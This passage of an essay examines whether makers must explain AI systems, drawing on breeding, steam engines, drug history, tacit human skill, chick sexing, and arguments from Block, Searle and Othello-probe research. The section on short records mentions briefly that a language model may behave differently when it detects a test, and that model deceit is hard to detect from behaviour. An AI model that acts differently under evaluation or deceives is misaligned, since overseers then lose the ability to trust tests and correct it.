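People have made and used plenty of things before they understood them, and those cases show how much each premise supports.

### Breeders, engine builders and chemists

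People kept dogs for well over 10,000 years, and grew wheat for about as long, before anyone knew about genes. Breeders chose parents and kept the offspring they liked, without knowing what had changed inside them. Training a network is similar, because it also selects for results without specifying how to achieve them. Amodei compares training to growing a plant, and a footnote to his essay lists economies and human brain development among systems people understand in principle but not in detail.

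Early steam engines are a weaker precedent. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of how heat does work. Newcomen didn't know the physics that limits an engine's efficiency, but he had put in the boiler, the valves and the piston for a purpose, so he could explain how his engine worked and what would happen if a valve stuck.

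Medicines such as aspirin and lithium are different again, because chemists knew exactly what was in the tablets but didn't know enough about the human body, which nobody designed. Drug companies sold aspirin from 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood since the middle of the twentieth century, and nobody is certain why it works.

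Amodei's claim is roughly right about machines but too strong for everything people make. Breeders did not know how the organisms they produced worked inside, although they started with organisms that already existed.

### Access, responsibility and the choice to build

Being able to read every weight has little to do with having made the network. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can read them, while a customer who uses a model over the internet can't. Biologists have similar access to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which nobody made and whose 302 neurons they mapped in 1986. They can also read the genome of wheat, but nobody thinks bakers should wait for biologists to explain it before using flour. Good access makes an explanation easier to obtain and removes an excuse for not investigating, but someone still has to say why the explanation is worth having.

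Responsibility is a better reason to think that makers owe something, though often what they owe isn't an explanation. The owner of a dog that bites a child has to answer for the injury, and she should have kept the dog on a lead, but she doesn't have to explain how its brain works. Manufacturers likewise have to test their products, warn customers about known dangers and withdraw products that turn out to be harmful.

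The makers of a thing may need an explanation after something has gone wrong. When boilers kept exploding on American steamboats in the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated with money from the federal government. One popular theory was that overheated boilers broke water down into hydrogen, which then exploded. The Institute's experiments ruled this out. Anyone who believed the theory would have guarded against the wrong danger, so engineers who wanted to prevent more deaths needed to know the actual cause. In such cases, responsibility does justify demanding a causal explanation, but only of the failure.

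It also matters whether another person can take responsibility for a decision. In a 2025 review of the arguments about medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against letting unexplained systems act on their own, but no comparable case against all unexplained medical AI.

The premise that the maker could have refrained most clearly separates makers from observers. An astronomer has no say in whether stars exist, but a developer who doesn't know what a network will do can decide not to release it. If she releases it anyway, it seems fair to expect a good reason.

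But the reason doesn't have to be an explanation. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In response, the United States passed a law in 1962 that required drug companies to show through well-controlled studies that their products worked, but not to explain how. Biologists didn't identify a protein through which thalidomide causes these defects until 2010, and many patients would have died if every new drug had been held back until a similar discovery was made.

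A plausible explanation can do harm. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well for many of these patients.

Amodei could not base much of an argument on the option to refrain anyway, because he thinks people can steer the technology's progress but not stop it. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but any one company can still decide not to release a particular model.

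### Short records and many copies

New things deserve more caution than old ones, whether or not anyone can explain them. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but contained so much of a natural toxin that they withdrew it three years later. Farmers had grown potatoes for thousands of years, but that experience didn't show that a new variety was safe. Breeders now measure these toxins in new varieties before release.

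An explanation can sometimes take the place of a track record. A structural engineer can say how much weight a new bridge will bear before anyone has crossed it, because she knows how the loads and materials affect one another. Testing can also make up for the lack of a track record, and usually does for new potato varieties and new pills.

Testing is less reliable for a language model than for a pill, because the model might behave differently when it detects a test, as the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested. Amodei compares trying to detect deceit from a model's behaviour with asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may be of some use but is obviously unreliable. Here the lack of a trustworthy record does support a demand for explanation, because developers can't make up for it just by running more tests of the same kind.

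Copying changes the pattern of risk. Suppose each of 1,000 fields has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the fields fail independently, the farmers lose about ten a year and practically never lose them all. If every field holds identical plants with the same weakness, the farmers lose none in most years, but about once a century they lose all 1,000. The average loss is the same, but losing every field at once could cause a famine.

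Something like this happened in 1970. Most American maize carried a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which stopped the plants from producing pollen and so saved seed companies a lot of work by hand. A new strain of fungus was especially damaging to plants with the trait, and it destroyed about 15 per cent of the country's crop. The companies went back to other kinds of seed, and the emergency was over long before biologists identified the gene responsible in the late 1980s.

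The maize case mainly supports precautions such as using several different models, releasing new ones gradually and being able to withdraw them quickly. But copying also makes an explanation more useful, because researchers who explain a network once learn something about every copy.

### Whether makers owe written rules

None of these premises requires a maker to write out a network's rules. The boiler investigators needed to know what caused explosions. A developer who suspects that a model behaves differently in tests needs to know which parts produce the difference and what happens when she changes them. Amodei similarly hopes for a kind of brain scan that would very likely detect problems such as a tendency to deceive, and Anthropic aims to be able to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He doesn't think governments should mandate such scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should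 require companies to do.

Some laws give people a right to reasons. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. But an applicant who wants to know why a bank turned her down needs the reasons for that decision, not a list of everything the program might do. The bank owes her those reasons because it has power over her, whether or not it made the program.

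One advantage of written rules over testing a network part by part is that a reader may notice a problem she hadn't thought to look for. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program, trained on the same records, produced readable rules, one of which stated that asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues later explained that hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used such predictions to decide who could go home might have sent away some of the patients in most danger.

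The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others that they couldn't see. They could have tested it for the asthma pattern by changing the entry for asthma and watching the predicted risk, but only once they knew to check asthma. The hospital could also have used the network only to predict who would survive with the usual care, which it did well. The researchers wanted readable rules because of the danger to patients, and that reason would have been just as strong if nobody at the hospital had known who made the program.

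## The comparison with human skill

The pneumonia researchers rejected a neural network because nobody could read its rules. Yet hospitals let experienced doctors decide who can go home, and few doctors could write out a procedure for judging how ill a patient looks. Some people think this is inconsistent, and defend AI systems with what is known as the parity argument:

1. People recognise faces, speak grammatically and play chess without being able to state an algorithm for doing so.
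2. We credit them with understanding all the same.
3. So understanding something doesn't require being able to state an algorithm for it.
4. A machine should not have to meet a standard that people fail.
5. So a missing symbolic algorithm cannot count against the claim that an AI system understands.

*Human black boxes*, a 2023 blog post, makes the comparison informally. A football coach who has watched more than 10,000 hours of the game has a good sense of what is happening on the pitch but may not be able to express it in simple terms. The post concludes that the coach understands football anyway.

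An algorithm can be "missing" because the skilled person can't state it, because nobody has found it yet, or because it doesn't exist. Most of the evidence for the first premise concerns only what skilled people can say.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a familiar face among a million others, but usually can't say how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which a person shows in skilled performance but cannot fully state.

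He had earlier discussed cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve brings her upright again. How sharp the curve must be depends on her speed:

r = v² / (g tan θ)

Here r is the radius of the curve, v is the cyclist's speed, θ is the angle at which she leans and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and at twice the speed and the same lean it is four times as large. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it won't keep a beginner on a bicycle. But Polanyi thought that skilled people follow rules without knowing that they do, so his work gives no support to the idea that the algorithm doesn't exist.

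In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that a skilled person must sometimes act intelligently without consulting a rule. Suppose a chess player always had to think of a suitable rule and then apply it in order to play intelligently. She could choose that rule well or badly, so she would need a second rule to choose it intelligently, a third to choose the second, and so on, and she would never move a piece.

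Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people can act on their knowledge of a fact without calling it to mind, as when they turn a handle to open a door. Even if Ryle was right, his argument applies only to consulting rules. A computer's circuits carry out each instruction in a chess program without looking up how to do so, yet the program consists entirely of written rules. A chess player's brain might also carry out a procedure that somebody could write down.

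Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, went further. He and his brother Stuart argued that people follow rules as beginners but stop using them as they become experts. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This informal demonstration suggests that he could play well with little conscious calculation, but he might still have been applying rules unconsciously.

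The builders of expert systems had similar trouble when they interviewed specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, described getting knowledge out of experts as the field's bottleneck. A specialist would agree to a rule and then, when shown a case, explain that it didn't apply there. Dreyfus thought these specialists were reciting rules they had learned as beginners and no longer used.

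In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two ways of getting rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They got one set of rules by interviewing a plant pathologist and the other by running a computer program on a few hundred diagnosed plants. The program's rules were more accurate on new cases. So there were better rules than the ones from the interviews, and a person could read them.

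### Rules that somebody found later

Philosophers often cite people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex as an example of tacit knowledge. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that these experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. Hatcheries that sell eggs need the experts because male chicks cost money to feed and will never lay. The expert opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead, and puts the chick in one tray or another. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy.

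Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for a rule. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 photographs. Comparing these areas, they saw that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read, and tested people who knew nothing about chicks on the same photographs. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

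| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | not retested |

A minute of instruction hadn't made the novices better than professionals. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live chicks, whose beads they could press to see the shape more clearly. Nor had the novices learned to handle the birds. But the instructions changed which photographs they got wrong. The correlation between the novices' and professionals' scores on each photograph rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. When Biederman and Shiffrar randomly split the five professionals into two groups, the correlation between the groups was only 0.57.

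Similar mistakes are some evidence that the rule resembles the professionals' method as well as matching their answers. The evidence is limited because a few of the photographs made a concave bead look convex, which would have misled anyone who judged by shape.

The professionals could also describe more of their skill than the usual story implies. They knew where to look, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". The rule didn't cover everything they knew. They had spent years learning rare types, and one had heard that there were more than 1,000 for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that the professionals recognised these by comparing them with remembered examples. If so, the skill combines a short rule with a long list of exceptions, which would surprise neither side of the dispute about compact algorithms.

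Catching a ball is another skill with a rule that its owners rarely know. Ignore air resistance, and suppose a ball travels towards a fielder at a horizontal speed u and stays in the air for a time T. After t seconds, its height is ½gt(T − t). If the fielder is standing where it will land, its horizontal distance from her is u(T − t). Dividing height by distance gives the tangent of the angle at which she looks up (measured from where the ball left the ground, for simplicity):

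tan α = gt / 2u

The factor T − t has cancelled out, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. With u at 20 metres per second and g rounded to 10, it rises by 0.25 every second. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind her and she should run back. If it slows down, she should run forward. She doesn't need to know the ball's speed or work out where it will land. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed that fielders use this rule, and Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes later found that people running to catch balls moved roughly as it predicts. Later research found that many people who could catch well gave a wrong account of how their gaze moved while catching.

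Researchers now search for such rules automatically. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained tiny networks to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six tasks where some options paid off more often than others. Networks with only one to four units often predicted these choices better than psychologists' standard models and as well as much larger networks. The researchers could plot how each unit's activity changed after rewarded and unrewarded choices, and identify a strategy from the plots.

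That year, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had a language model write short programs to predict the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies, keep the best ones and try to improve them. The resulting programs also beat the leading hand-made models. Both projects studied simple, repeated choices, and a program that predicts choices may not follow the brain's steps. Still, rats and flies can't explain their choices, and the people probably couldn't have described these programs either.

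Language may need a much longer description. Many English speakers accept "Who do you wanna beat?" but not "Who do you wanna win?", although both are fine with "want to". Linguists explain the difference by the role of "who", which is the subject of "win" but the object of "beat". Few of these speakers could state the rule they follow. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002) contains many such rules and is more than 1,800 pages long, but it is still incomplete.

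Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported in 2017 that neurons in one part of a monkey's brain each respond to a particular direction in a mathematical space of possible faces. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face that the monkey was seeing from the activity of about 200 of these neurons. Researchers could therefore describe part of how the monkey's brain represents faces, even though the monkey can't state anything about them.

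These cases give us less reason to conclude that there is no algorithm when an expert can't say how she does something. We would have even less reason to conclude this about a trained network, because anyone with access can inspect its weights.

### How well people report their own reasons

People who can't state their method often give one anyway. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. When explaining their choice, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it.

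In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give a participant the photograph she had rejected, then asked why she had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and sometimes cited features that only the rejected face had.

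Both experiments involve low-stakes choices between identical or similar options, so they don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. A shopper who buys the cheapest stockings because she is short of money probably knows why. But an explanation can be sincere and fluent and still be inaccurate, whether it comes from a person or from the language model whose explanation described the schoolbook method of addition when it had used a different one.

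People also overestimate how well they understand one another. Young (2022) reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to unexplained decisions by algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. On their account, we assume that other people decide much as we think we do, and we are less inclined to assume this about a computer program.

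### Teaching chess by example

Experts can pass on knowledge they can't state. Chick sexers, for example, learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

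They first looked for concepts inside the program. For a given position, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations, so the researchers compared the one it preferred with others that it had rated lower. They searched for a direction v in the network's activity that was at least as strongly present throughout the preferred continuation:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activity at move t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same point of a worse one. Many directions would satisfy this condition. The researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most entries zero.

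They then kept only the concepts that passed two checks. Another program had to improve at the relevant positions after studying examples of the concept, and the concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They compared 17,184 positions to see where in the network such information might be, and found that AlphaZero's games produced a wider variety of activity than human games in two of the later layers.

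In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

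Four of the world's top grandmasters tried positions that called for these concepts, studied examples of AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. The results suggest that they became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. But the study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier scores, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The chick study controlled for practice by retesting novices who had received no instructions.

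If the improvement is real, the grandmasters learned something about chess that nobody had written down as a rule. That supports the parity argument, because we would ordinarily say they understood chess better afterwards. But it doesn't mean they understood how AlphaZero works, just as a trainee can learn chick sorting from a professional without learning anything about the professional's brain.

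### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) apply a version of the parity argument to decisions about bail, parole and loans. They think people demand more transparency from machines than from human officials, probably because people overestimate how transparent officials are. A judge gives reasons for a sentence but can't say what happened in her brain as she weighed the factors. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth.

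Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to decide what kind of explanation is appropriate. One can explain what a thing does by its physics, by how its parts work together, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a house. A description of billions of neurons would not help anyone who wanted to know why she stayed in.

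Zerilli and colleagues want decision software to give explanations at a similar level. For example, an insurer's program could show a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10 per cent or less of her driving had been at night. This answers a what-if question without describing any internal part, so it meets Woodward's minimum condition but not the mechanists' stricter one. In 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended against using any AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that this could keep useful systems out of the fields where they might do the most good.

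They also reply to several defences of a stricter standard for machines. One is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They point out that a supreme court can too, and they think the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever decides. Another is that nobody can punish an algorithm. They answer that people need punishments because they have motives that can lead them astray, and machines don't. But they accept that a stricter standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

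*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard of transparency. Its main example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the control system a wrong reading of the aircraft's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the system relied on a single sensor. An explanation that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it would leave that out.

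Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the workings of a brain can matter too. When a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, doctors cite the disorder and not a desire to insult people. But scientists often can't explain human behaviour in this way, while engineers can examine an algorithm and change it. Partly for this reason, and partly because the designer is responsible for the algorithm, Günther and Kasirzadeh think people should expect more of it by default.

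Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that beliefs and desires may not explain some networks. Suppose an image classifier looks for dogs using a quantity such as x₁⁷x₄∛x₅ / x₂³, where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity, so people can't explain the classifier's output with the kind of reasons that Zerilli and colleagues want. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that people must then rely on explanations of the network's design.

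The aircraft example supports this less well than it seems to. Engineers had written the rules of Boeing's control system, so investigators could find the reliance on one sensor in its design. A trained network's design doesn't show what the network does with the pixels, so researchers have to investigate the weights to find out. Günther and Kasirzadeh do give a good reason to try: researchers can access a network's parts far more easily than a brain's.

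Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, challenges the premise that people and machines are equally opaque. He argues that giving a reason is partly a commitment. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to apply the same test to the next applicant, and will criticise her if she doesn't. So she tends to act on that reason from then on, even if it wasn't why she rejected the first applicant.

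Choice blindness provides some evidence for this. In follow-up experiments, people who had defended the wrong photograph tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had taken. The change in their attitudes was still present a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the side they were told they had taken.

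Peters contrasts this with software that explains a separate decision-making program. Suppose the explaining software attributes a prediction about reoffending to age, when the program actually uses ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. The program will go on using ethnicity, because the explanation has no effect on it.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, which seems right. But the recruiter's later consistency doesn't help the applicant she has already rejected, who still doesn't know the real reason. The contrast with humans is also weaker for language models than for the systems he discusses. Once a chatbot has stated a reason, that text becomes part of its input and can influence its next answer. This effect normally ends with the conversation, though, and the chatbot has no colleagues who remember what it said last month.

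### What the parity argument proves

Grandmasters understand chess, though nobody can write down how they choose their moves. It would therefore be arbitrary to deny that a machine understands chess just because nobody can state the rules it follows. But this doesn't show that the machine does understand chess, any more than a person's inability to explain her moves shows that she is a grandmaster.

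The argument also doesn't show that we understand the machine. The coach understands football without knowing how his brain produces that understanding. If people understand neither brains nor trained networks in detail, both still need to be investigated.

*Human black boxes* grants in a footnote that complaints about unexplained AI are more reasonable when the comparison is with scientific models, because people design those partly to convey knowledge. A coach's job is to win matches, and he can do that without conveying everything he knows. If a researcher uses a network to predict which patients will respond to a drug, the prediction may help a doctor, but it doesn't yet explain why the drug works.

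The fourth premise, that machines should not have to meet a standard that people fail to meet, is the most doubtful when the argument moves from understanding to trust. Even if people and machines explain themselves equally badly, there may be other reasons to trust people.

### What trust in people rests on

Hatcheries kept careful records of chick sexers' errors but didn't ask them to explain how they told males from females. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each chick classified correctly and charged the sexer 35 cents for each mistake. At 99 per cent accuracy, the sexer earned 64 cents per 100 chicks, and at 97 per cent she owed the hatchery 8 cents. When several sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked. The hatcheries trusted their sexers because they could check the results and penalize mistakes.

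Often nobody can check every result, so people rely on what humans have in common. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and infers that she will cope with thousands of situations that didn't come up. This inference works fairly well because people who can steer through traffic can nearly always recognise a lorry painted an unusual colour. Examiners don't need to test for that and may never think to.

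In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people, but argues that the parity argument overlooks how their hidden processes differ. Human processes developed slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same from one person to another, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and depend on different data and goals. A machine could therefore fail, or discriminate, in ways that people have never had to watch for.

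Someone who knew only human players would have had little reason to suspect that a player as strong as the Go program KataGo would misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of a chess network, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. This suggests that strong play can depend on unfamiliar processes, although the deeper layers might still contain those concepts in a form that was harder to detect.

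Hill calls human processes "safe", which is too strong given the harm people have done to one another, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that human failings are familiar. Laws, audits and second signatures exist because people know that officials take bribes, get tired and favour their friends. Peters describes a related argument by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure that judicial norms and other social checks can make up for the limits of individual reasoning. For example, a judge may be wrong about her own motives, but she works in public, under rules that others can hold her to.

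Trust doesn't always require a shared make-up. Blind people trust guide dogs to lead them across roads, though a dog's senses and interests differ greatly from a person's and nobody has explained in detail how the dog decides that it is safe to cross. Trainers have tested the dog for months, its owner gets to know it over years, and people have lived with dogs long enough to know what frightens or distracts them.

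Explanation usually becomes more important when these other supports fail. If a reliable colleague suddenly starts making strange decisions, her record no longer reassures people, and they want to know what has changed. A newly trained AI system starts in a weaker position than she did, because it has no long record and nobody can safely assume it will fail as people do. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if one kind of AI changed as slowly as people do and people had observed it long enough to find it equally predictable. At present, developers often replace a model before its users have had that much time with it.

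## When a system may be said to understand a domain

The owner of a guide dog can trust it at a busy junction without thinking it understands the highway code. Likewise, people could rely on a chess network or a language model and still disagree about whether it understands chess or physics.

Three obvious standards could settle the disagreement. To understand a domain, a system might have to state the domain's rules, answer questions about it correctly, or produce its answers from internal states that track how the domain works. Teachers seldom have to choose between these standards, because a good student usually meets all of them. But philosophers have thought up cases that meet one and fail another.

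### A machine that looks up its answers

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 judging a machine by whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. Ned Block, a philosopher, replied in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that would pass without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

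Nobody could build this machine. If each line had only 100 sensible continuations, a 100-line conversation would have 10²⁰⁰ versions, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument doesn't require building it, because he wanted to show that a system could answer perfectly and still have the intelligence of a toaster, and therefore that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

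The entries in Block's list are independent of one another. If a programmer mistyped the reply to "Which country is Paris in?", every other reply about Paris would still be correct. A person who came to believe that Paris is in Spain would also be wrong about its language, its currency before the euro and the best train from Madrid. Chess endgame tables are a real example of Block's kind of machine, since nothing in them corresponds to a passed pawn or a trapped king.

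Block's machine would need an impossibly large list of stored answers. A real system that answers well over a wide enough range can't store every answer, so it must work many of them out. This counts against the view, sometimes held by critics, that language models are practical versions of Block's machine that continue a text by matching it against stored patterns of words. But a system could work out its answers with crude rules of thumb, so good answers don't show how much of the subject's structure it tracks.

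### A man who follows the rules

Correct answers are therefore not enough for understanding, and being able to state the rules isn't necessary. People who reject "Who do you wanna win?" understand English even if they can't say what is wrong with the sentence. The remaining question is whether following the right rules is enough.

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant receives a badly burned hamburger and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and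 he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of the Chinese. A computer following the same instructions has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand the stories either.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two sets of abilities with little contact between them. He couldn't say in English what the man in the restaurant had ordered, but he could produce the right answer if asked in Chinese.

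Others proposed putting the program into a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols for hamburgers would be connected with hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him as yet more symbols he couldn't read. Still others suggested a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man who does this by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. But a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though none of her neurons does. Searle thought brains have causal powers that a program cannot provide, though he left it to biologists to find out what those powers are.

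The man in the room is one part of the system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, so his report is poor evidence about whether the system understands. The thought experiment also leaves the instructions mostly unspecified. If they are a list of conversations, the room is Block's machine. If they tell the man to keep a record of who ordered what, and to change it when the waiter brings the wrong dish, the room contains a record that tracks the story. This makes no difference to Searle, who asks whether the symbols mean anything to the system. Someone who agrees with him can still ask which of two rooms tracks its stories better, and researchers can test that.

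### Stored sums and suggestive names

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) uses arithmetic to illustrate what Block's machine lacks. It imagines a world where people add by instinct, without knowing how. Their calculators look up sums that experts have typed in one at a time, for numbers up to a hundred. Philosophers there say that the calculators only simulate addition. Engineers think the remedy is to store more sums, and one expert hopes for a machine that can learn them by reading the web. Nobody realises that a short procedure can generate every sum.

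In *Truly Part of You*, from the same year, Yudkowsky suggested telling understanding from stored facts by asking whether a person could regenerate a piece of knowledge after losing it. A calculator with an adding circuit can work out that seven and six make thirteen without a record of the answer, but one that looks up its sums can't recover the answer if the record is lost.

Researchers can't easily delete one fact from a network, but they can leave it out of training and check whether the network still produces it. The network that learned to add modulo 113 gave correct answers for thousands of pairs left out of its training. The test suits arithmetic better than history, though. Historians who forget the date of a battle can't work it out from principles, but that doesn't mean they understand the battle any less.

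Yudkowsky's essay drew on an older complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs impressive English names. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott told him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some understanding. Many programs of the time stored the statement that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels. Without the English words, nobody could have guessed that the link was about happiness.

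Researchers who label the features inside a language model run the same risk, although they choose the label after the model has learned the feature. One way to reduce the risk is to check the label against evidence that would be the same if the feature had an arbitrary name, such as G0034. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes how Anthropic's researchers did this for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

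### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that a network can track a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times after it is placed, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

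In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues described a network they had trained only on lists of moves. It never saw a board or the rules, but it nearly always produced legal moves, even in games that began with a move the researchers had kept out of its training. That exclusion removed about a quarter of all possible games. The researchers also used probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity, and the best probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

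These probes were fairly complicated, so a sceptic could suspect that the probes were computing the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes were enough if they classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Both groups also changed the network's record of the board partway through a run, and the network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

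Li compared the network to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people call out their Othello moves, and one day starts calling out legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch, arranged like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that fits the new arrangement. The seeds stand for the network's internal representation of the board, and Block's machine has nothing like it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found similar representations in larger and more recent language models trained on the game.

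It's less clear how much else the network can do with its board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, and all of them nearly always chose legal moves. The researchers then gave each network small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position by different routes. On this test, where 1 is a perfect score, the transformer scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained transformer. It was worse than the untrained one at telling different positions apart.

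The networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained some of the networks further to output the whole board, the boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards only legal moves.

But the earlier training helped a lot on some more ordinary questions about the board. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. So the network has a usable representation of the board, though it doesn't rely on it as consistently as a human player would.

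### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment concerned planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

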